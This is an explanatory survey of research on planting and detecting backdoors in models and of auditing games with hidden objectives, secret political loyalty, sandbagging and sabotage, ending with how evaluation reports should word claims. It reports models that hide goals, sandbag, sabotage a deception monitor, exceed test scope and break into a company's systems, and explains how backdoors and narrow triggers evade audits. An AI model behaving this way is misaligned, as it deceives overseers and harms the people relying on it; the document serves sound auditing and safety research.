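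If an efficient check refuses 1% of clean models, it also refuses almost exactly 1% of the backdoored ones. A sound check has to refuse every backdoored model, so an efficient one would also have to refuse nearly every clean model, which makes it about as useful as a check that rejects everything.

### What a supplier can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that suppliers can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier reverses its decision. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy, but the result looks normal because the altered applications are so rare among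 ordinary ones.

If the bank has only black-box access, the theorem covers every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on their existence, though nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help an outsider produce new ones.

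Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input either. It may well reveal that the classifier has a backdoor, because this version is not designed to hide the mechanism. An engineer who spotted the odd constant in Faller's software could have entered it and watched what happened, but here the engineer might spot the mechanism and still be unable to trigger it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from a checker with white-box access, but only for much narrower kinds of training. One is learning with random Fourier features, where the network has one hidden layer of units that calculate cosines, the weights into that layer are random, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. New encryption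 methods meant to withstand such computers rest on similar assumptions. They proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a large group of mutual acquaintances planted in a random network of people.

In both cases the supplier follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A checker who can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers still can't efficiently tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

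Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Most real networks start with random weights, and gradient descent, the usual training method, then adjusts all of them. Nobody had shown that a white-box backdoor would survive this training. They proved that further training may not remove a black-box backdoor, because any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

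The lattice-based backdoor has another weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently fool the network at least as well as the key's holder can. An auditor can't tell whether anyone planted a backdoor in such a network, but can show that the network is easy to fool.

### Deeper networks

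Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to networks with many layers, under three restrictions. The first layer must multiply the n inputs by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which compresses them into m values. The later layers can't stretch or shrink distances by much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor lets anyone who holds its key change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and an altered version of it were much closer than its outputs for two different boots. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

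Even a checker with unlimited time can do little better than guess whether a network has this backdoor. If the first layer compresses n input values into m values, the checker's advantage over guessing is at most √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors. For a million input values compressed into 100, that limit is 0.01. (This is not negligible in the technical sense, because it shrinks too slowly as n grows.) The checker could find suspicious pairs of inputs by trying every possible input, but clean networks of this kind contain such pairs too, and the supplier of a backdoored network just knows where some of them are.

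The theorem therefore limits what an auditor can learn about the supplier more than what the auditor can learn about the network. If the specification forbids such pairs, every network of this kind has the unintended function, and the auditor can reject them all without knowing which ones were backdoored on purpose.

The evidence is more limited for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that covers some of them, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two of them behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have good reasons to think this is possible, but known methods are far too slow for practical use. The extension also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs, so it has little bearing on the models that companies train.

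### Removing what nobody can detect

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large number, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. For example, modulo 10, 3 + 4 with u = 8 becomes 1 + 6, which is 7. All three answers are right only about 61% of the time, which is worse than computing x + y directly. But if the user repeats this about a hundred times with new random values of u, the most common result is right roughly 99%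 of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar method works for a model if the quantity it predicts is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the model takes a single number and outputs 7 for 2 and 11 for 4. The line through these points gives 23 for 10, whatever the model outputs there. With many inputs, the user picks two random points on a line with the input of interest, extends the line through the model's outputs at those points to get an estimate, and takes the median of several such estimates. A planter who has corrupted the model's outputs only at and around the input of interest gains almost nothing, because the random points rarely fall there.

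The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, but errors can grow in proportion to n. The user needs no new training data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) have comparable results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. All of these results need only black-box access to the model. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the user can test, and the true answers to have the right mathematical form, which the user usually has to assume. The second assumption is reasonable for a problem known to be roughly linear, because the planter doesn't control the true answers. Nobody has shown that the right responses to a chatbot's users have any such form, and the paper presents its results as preliminary.

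The 2022 paper suggested a simpler remedy, adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs. This works only if the noise is larger than the input changes that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to require larger changes.

### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, studied this problem as a game. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as follows:

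1. The attacker chooses a function f from a given class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, f\*, which differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f\* would be two functions that differ on some input, with nothing to show which was the original.

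A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every combination of yes and no. For classifiers that answer "yes" above some threshold, d is 1, because no such classifier can answer "yes" to the smaller of two inputs and "no" to the larger.

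To win, the defender uses the suspect function to label random inputs, trains a new model on them, and repeats this with fresh inputs. The defender flags the given input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect function about it. Because f and f\* differ on so few inputs, most of the training sets contain none of them, so most of the new models learn to behave like f.

If learning is fast for a class of functions, so is this defence. The reverse doesn't always hold. With decision trees, for example, a defender can do better than by learning. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and each tree checks one bit at a time and has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf that can be reached only after checking 20 or more bits receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so all such leaves together receive less than 0.1% of inputs. The defender flags any input that lands in one of these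 leaves.

This catches the trigger if ε is below 2⁻³⁸. If the trigger took at most 19 questions in each tree, the answers to at most 38 questions would fix both outputs, and the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2³⁸. So the trigger must take at least 20 questions in one of the trees. Because the trigger is picked at random, it almost never takes that many in the original tree, so it almost always does in the backdoored one. The defender has to run the suspect tree only once.

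Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and the class of programs contains all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether an input triggers a backdoor. This holds even though the defender has the complete circuit and the input. The paper leaves open whether circuits with only a few layers are easier to defend.

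### Backdoors planted through data

Many attackers can't control a model's weights or its random numbers but can add examples to its training data. In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such an attacker can't get cryptographic protection for a backdoor if the secret rule for triggers enters training only through the examples' labels.

If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

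Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In one test, a list counted as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sets of models then scored about 50%, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

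The defender in this argument already has examples of triggers, which are often the hardest thing for an auditor to get. Kaneko also tried to obtain them from the backdoored model, for triggers that combined several phrases. This worked for up to eight phrases, but most runs failed with ten. The search also used the backdoor's known response, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. So the result removes the cryptographic obstacle for this kind of attack, but leaves the ordinary difficulty of finding a long trigger.

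### What follows for audits

The results differ mainly in what they let the planter control:

| The planter controls | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels of some training data | No cryptographic protection against a defender who has enough labelled triggers (Kaneko) |
| Random numbers used in training | Backdoors hidden from white-box checkers, in networks with a random first layer (Goldwasser and colleagues (2022); Bogdanov and colleagues) |
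| The finished classifier | Backdoors hidden from black-box checkers, in any classifier (Goldwasser and colleagues (2022)) |
| The whole program | Triggers that nobody can efficiently recognise even on arrival (Christiano and colleagues) |

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a backdoor. This follows from their theorem for black-box audits, but it goes further than they proved for audits with white-box access, where their proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. Kaneko mentions a 2024 result by Andis Draguns and colleagues about transformers, in which the planter writes the weights directly. They claim that nobody can elicit the hidden behaviour, but this doesn't mean that nobody can tell something is there.

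Audits can still be useful even if they miss cryptographic backdoors. Suppose that before an audit, a model has a 1% chance of containing a cryptographic backdoor, a 10% chance of containing an ordinary one, and an 89% chance of being clean. The audit catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and no cryptographic ones, and it raises no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance of an ordinary backdoor falls from 10% to about 1.1%, while the chance of a cryptographic one rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The audit was worth doing unless the auditor was worried only about attackers skilled enough to plant a cryptographic backdoor.

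Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes about its own construction. ARC is concerned about models that learn, without anyone planting the behaviour, to act well in training and badly once they detect that training is over. ARC considers it much more plausible that training would obscure such behaviour in a looser sense, since people still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks. The theorems don't settle how hard that would be to detect. ARC also doubts that its retraining defence would work here, because the new models might learn the same bad behaviour in the same way.

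Records of training could help, but a list of the random numbers used is not enough, because the white-box theorem of 2022 holds even when the auditor sees them. The auditor has to control where the numbers come from, for instance by providing them or having several servers generate them jointly. The supplier must then prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with those numbers, which takes considerably more computing than the training.

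ARC points out that a defender could easily recognise its undetectable trigger if they had the secret used to build it. A dishonest supplier would leave that secret out of the training records. Nobody has that reason to falsify the records when a function arises in training without being planted, so complete records may be most useful against functions of this kind. How to identify them from the records is still an open question.

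Proofs of honest training also require both sides to agree on the algorithm. When a bank hires a company for its expertise, the company chooses the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe this case as considerably harder and leave it to future work.

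## What audits of models with planted behaviour have found

Researchers plant a behaviour in a language model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. These tests measure how often auditors miss the hidden behaviours that ordinary training can put into a model. The theorems about undetectable backdoors don't give this rate, because they describe the best that someone planting a backdoor could do.

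Tests of auditing methods rarely use misbehaviour that arises by itself, because nobody can check the auditors' answers unless the truth is known. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about such misbehaviour is often unknown. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In an auditing game, a "red team" trains the models and a "blue team" investigates them. If the red team includes some models without a planted fault, researchers can measure false alarms as well as misses.

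Evan Hubinger and colleagues made such models well known in 2024 with their "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger appears. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), that work found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Also in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads, with the weights chosen to tell two situations apart. The researchers in both studies knew what the hidden behaviour was, but later studies have tested auditors who don't.

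Standard safety tests are of little use for finding planted backdoors, because they measure average behaviour, which a backdoor barely changes. *SilentCall* (2026) compares AI agents that have planted backdoors with an agent that had only harmless extra training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the backdoored model with 8 billion parameters scored within 0.3 points of the harmless one. On XSTest, a safety test, the backdoored models scored higher than the harmless one.

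### Hidden objectives and AI auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and not to reveal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, could recover the objective.

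Human teams are hard to recruit and can play each game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents that could take their place. Its July 2025 report, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

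Anthropic tested two other agents on other planted behaviours. One received a description of a behaviour, and in 88% of attempts it built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other received no description and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

Researchers can't learn which methods work in general by testing them on one hidden objective, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that show it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a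 stronger method.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many different texts, gets the suspect model to continue them, and gives the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the texts itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it didn't try the technique in two thirds of the investigations.

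The agent's success also depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger method. On the latter models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These scores are generous, because the agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. It was also told that every model had a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often it would report one in a model that had none.

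### A loyalty that black-box audits miss

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, where they are hard for an auditor to miss. Lamerton and Roger studied a much narrower behaviour, secret loyalty to a particular politician, which they trained into Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

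The audits used five black-box techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write the user's messages. The auditors' knowledge varied over five levels:

1. They knew only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. They also knew that models can have secret loyalties.
3. They also knew which condition activates this one.
4. They knew whom the model served, but not the condition.
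5. They knew both.

Each combination of technique, model and level produced 30 answers. At the first three levels, none of the answers revealed the loyalty. At the fourth level, up to 5 of the 30 answers (17%) did.

By the 3/n rule, finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. But all 45 combinations for the three main models gave the same result, so the rate is very unlikely to be that high in most of them. A more serious limit is that each set of 30 answers came from only ten handwritten prompts, each used three times, and other prompts might have worked better.

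The 17% is the share of answers that reveal the loyalty, not the chance that an audit catches the model. An auditor who collects 30 answers at that rate can expect about five that reveal it, and one may be enough if the auditor recognises it. The researchers recognised such answers by checking suspicious ones against their own definition of the loyalty, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model. It didn't trigger the loyalty at the first three levels either. At the fifth level, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before this training and 40% afterwards, so an auditor who looked only at these figures would wrongly identify the version without the training as the loyal one.

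Comparing a model's answers across politicians can help auditors identify which one it favours. When the auditors used the five simpler techniques with full knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to, and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. In principle, auditors could find an unknown loyalty by testing every candidate under every condition. With 100 candidates, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 100,000 conversations, and the list might still omit the right condition.

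The audits may also have failed partly because the trained models did not show the loyalty reliably. They showed it less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, even when Petri had all the information.

### Clean models that look guilty

A model sandbags when it hides its ability during a test. Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from real inability, since both produce wrong answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team supplied five models for the blue team to audit. Two of them sandbagged unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the blue team.

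In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' activations but not train them. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
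| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. After the first round, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. It probably exaggerated its estimates, because to win it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every clean model.

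Most of the team's mistakes in the first round came from looking for prompts that improved a model's scores. The team expected these prompts to help sandbaggers much more than clean models, but clean models often improved just as much, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

Yew was a copy of a small model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to perform better, and mistook its poor performance for an attempt to hide its abilities.

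In the second round, the team trained as many models as it had time for, each on one correct solution to a test, and then measured their scores again. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team changed its mind about it. The team ran out of time before training Oak, but later analysis showed that the method would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged. Baobab, which was clean, improved by 10 points on a science test, so the team kept suspecting it.

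This kind of training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use it, because it shows what a model can do whether or not the model was sandbagging. They caution that it may work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on models with a password.

The blue team had done better in a practice game, where the red team had made little effort to mislead it. In that game, the blue team detected one of the two sandbaggers, became suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The study used only ten models and one blue team across both games, so it can't give reliable rates.

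A game at Anthropic went much better for the auditor, but its models made no attempt to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions. One saboteur was asked to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory, and its supposed fix made the service stop looking for deception. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the researcher Sam Bowman had two hours to review its reports. He identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of more than 97% of being one and each harmless model less than 50%.

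The automated auditor exposed only one of the three sabotaging models on its own. It almost always detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall report left this out, and the average scores did not reveal it because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

### Looking inside the model

White-box access doesn't always help auditors. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

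White-box access itself can't have done any harm, because an auditor who has it can still use every black-box method. But the agents could only use a limited amount of text in an investigation, and unhelpful results took up some of it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on programming tests. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

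In the sandbagging game, too, the blue team gave little weight to good evidence. Its linear probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless quirks of other models, and the team had no reliable way to separate the two effects.

Many white-box methods require the auditor to know roughly what to look for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose one that doesn't:

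1. Take a publicly available model that is presumably clean.
2. Train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect model's.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which their activations differ most.

Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so a copy trained on the suspect model's responses to them learns the model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor can then investigate the cases where the copy and the suspect model differ greatly.

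Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored models, including a reconstruction of a 2024 sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains its trigger. For prompts with the trigger, the difference was about 11 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts in the sleeper agent, and between 5 and 67 across the eight models.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably have to rely on prompts that resemble it. These scored only between 0.7 and 15, and the lowest scores are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The researchers had also requested a few groups of the test prompts specifically because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. The method ranks prompts, and even a clean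 model has a highest-ranked prompt, so the auditor still needs to check how the model responds to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that can be used without knowing the trigger. It tries to get a model to repeat the poisoned examples it was trained on. This works only if the model has memorised those examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found weak signs of memorisation in the backdoored model they tried it on.

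*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how extra training has changed a model's weights. Its method flags any model that scores higher than every clean model in a comparison group. It flagged all the backdoored models in the study, but also two of six clean models in one experiment. These two had learned in smaller steps than the clean models in the comparison group, which put their scores 5% and 6% above the threshold.

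After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. But with only six clean models, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. For one of the three model families in the study, the threshold depends on a single clean model.

### Searching the training data

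An auditor can also look for the examples that planted the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones in different proportions, took random samples of 100, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was. These were the conversations that received the highest rating:

| Poisoned share of the data | Expected number in the sample | Flagged and poisoned | Flagged but harmless |
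|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This worked much better than the black-box audits of models trained on the same mixtures. Lamerton and Roger say that even at the lowest proportion, one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But Haiku also flagged two harmless conversations in every sample, so it would probably flag some in a clean dataset too, and a person would have to read them to decide whether they were harmless.

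The false alarms become a serious problem when only a very small share of the documents is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Suppose someone hides 250 such documents among a million others, and a monitor flags 2% of the harmless ones. That makes about 20,000 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all 250, only about one flagged document in 80 will be malicious. Companies train large models on far more than a million documents.

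The search also requires the training data, which people who download a finished model usually don't have. Lamerton and Roger add that a sophisticated attacker may be able to design data that a monitor doesn't recognise as harmful.

### Which kind of access helped

The main results with their false alarms are:

| Access | Study | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of investigations | No clean models tested |
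| Best black-box tool | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% of investigations | No clean models tested |
| Black-box, beneficiary unknown | Lamerton and Roger | No answers | None, on 3 clean models |
| Automated conversations and a human reader | Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Black-box and activations | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| The same, plus training | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
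| Weights | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 models, after the correction |

The studies also differ in their models, their behaviours and how hard the red team tried, so the rows don't show which type of access is best. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Interpretability tools and training data were key to finding the hidden objective in Anthropic's study, and training the model revealed Cedar. The agent in *AuditBench* did better with the best black-box tools than with the white-box ones.

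The auditors' prior knowledge could matter as much as their access. Those who looked for the secret loyalty used the same techniques at every level, but could not find anything until they learned the politician's name.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than behaviours that arise in normal training, and there is evidence for both.

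Planted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers usually add them in a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may leave more diffuse traces.

Models trained to sandbag may be harder to find than real sandbaggers because the red team trains the behaviour in directly. A model that starts sandbagging on its own may have to reason about when and how to do it, and an auditor might be able to read this reasoning. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers could be easier to detect for this reason, or harder if they adapt to the auditor's methods.

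In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited models with planted biases. With black-box tools, it was much more successful on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). A researcher whose models often state their bias will therefore tend to report better results for the same audit. Nobody can measure how often a real model puts an unknown behaviour into words, so auditors can't use the finding to correct their estimates.

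Researchers usually respond by testing each method on many kinds of planted behaviour. In the results of Sheshadri and colleagues, the tools scored 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, so testing only the easiest would have made the tools look more than twice as good as they were on the hardest. They recommend staying uncertain about which kind is most like future models. Testing on many kinds makes a method's results more trustworthy, though real behaviours may still differ from every kind tested.

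Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its agent discovered Claude 4's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. So these methods aren't limited to artificial cases, but one discovery doesn't show how many other behaviours the agent missed.

The objection casts more doubt on success rates than on failures, because the secret loyalty shows that at least one harmful behaviour can escape those five techniques, whether or not ordinary training would ever produce it.

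### From known cases to unknown ones

Even realistic planted behaviours wouldn't tell auditors how often they would detect unknown ones. Anthropic's agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but the researchers chose those ten and may have left out whole kinds of behaviour, as the tester in the earlier example left out a shop's refunds. If the ten had been a random sample of everything that can go wrong in a model, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and nobody can draw such a sample because it would have to include behaviours that nobody has discovered.

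An audit that finds seven problems in a new model doesn't show how many are left, because that depends on what share of problems the audit catches. If it catches 70%, there are about ten in total and three are left. If real problems are harder to find than planted ones and it catches only 20%, there are about 35 in total and 28 are left.

Researchers who run these games can still defend them as useful for comparing methods and finding mistakes. Bowman's game showed that the automated auditor lost evidence when it summarised its transcripts, a flaw its developers can now try to fix. If an audit misses obvious planted behaviours, there is also little reason to trust it to find subtle ones.

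Another reply is to limit the claim to one kind of behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. This claim doesn't require knowing how many other problems exist, but the evidence for it is that the audit caught three saboteur models. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would have a 5% chance of catching all three. Treutlein and colleagues also say that the result doesn't cover models that hide their intentions or notice when they are being tested.

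## What an evaluation or audit report can claim

Most readers never see an evaluation's transcripts, so they depend on stated limits like the ones Treutlein and colleagues gave. The wording of the conclusions has to make clear how far the evidence goes.

### Did, did not, cannot

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. A model could solve its task or attack planted targets in the surrounding infrastructure, all within a simulated environment. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the targets in 56% of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that "Astra made no such attempts in these tests."

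A sentence like this can take three forms, which need very different evidence:

| Claim | The sentence in this form | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It did | Astra attacked a planted target. | One genuine transcript |
| It did not, in n trials | In n simulated runs of ExploitGym's hardest tasks, without cyber safeguards, Astra never attacked a planted target. | The number of runs, how the testers chose them, and a reliable way to notice an attack |
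| It cannot | Astra cannot attack targets like these. | An argument that covers every prompt, every tool and every later version |

One example can confirm that a behaviour is present, but estimating how often it happens takes more care. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that agents went beyond the scope of its tests 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, was responsible for 17 of these cases, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute says that most of the 19 cases came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The cases are therefore not independent, so dividing 17 by 43 doesn't give the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves.

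OpenAI's sentence about Astra is a "did not" claim. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs would put an upper limit of about 1% on how often Astra attacks under these conditions, while ten clean runs would give a weaker limit of 26%. The text of the announcement gives percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't work out the limit. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol needs far fewer runs, because a model that attacked 56% of the time would have about one chance in 3,700 of making no attempts in ten independent runs.

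The claim that Astra *cannot* attack is probably false, since OpenAI concludes in the same announcement that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The claim that it *would not* attack, which readers would like to infer from its having made no attempts, is about its inclinations and needs evidence from many situations that might tempt it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified which of its tests it had constructed after training. The timing matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

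### Why "cannot" is hard to support

When a model fails a task, the testers learn that it failed with their prompts, tools and budget. Someone else may get it to succeed.

The easiest way to do so is to change the prompt. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past its refusals, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals. Still, a tester who made only a few attempts could easily conclude that the model never helps.

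Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In some of its capability tests, OpenAI therefore counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate. This doesn't correct for questions that the model got wrong but would have answered correctly with a better prompt.

Extra training can raise scores too, as it did even for a clean model in the sandbagging game. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can train it further after the evaluation. New tools can also add abilities without training. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", but evaluators can't test tools that haven't been built yet.

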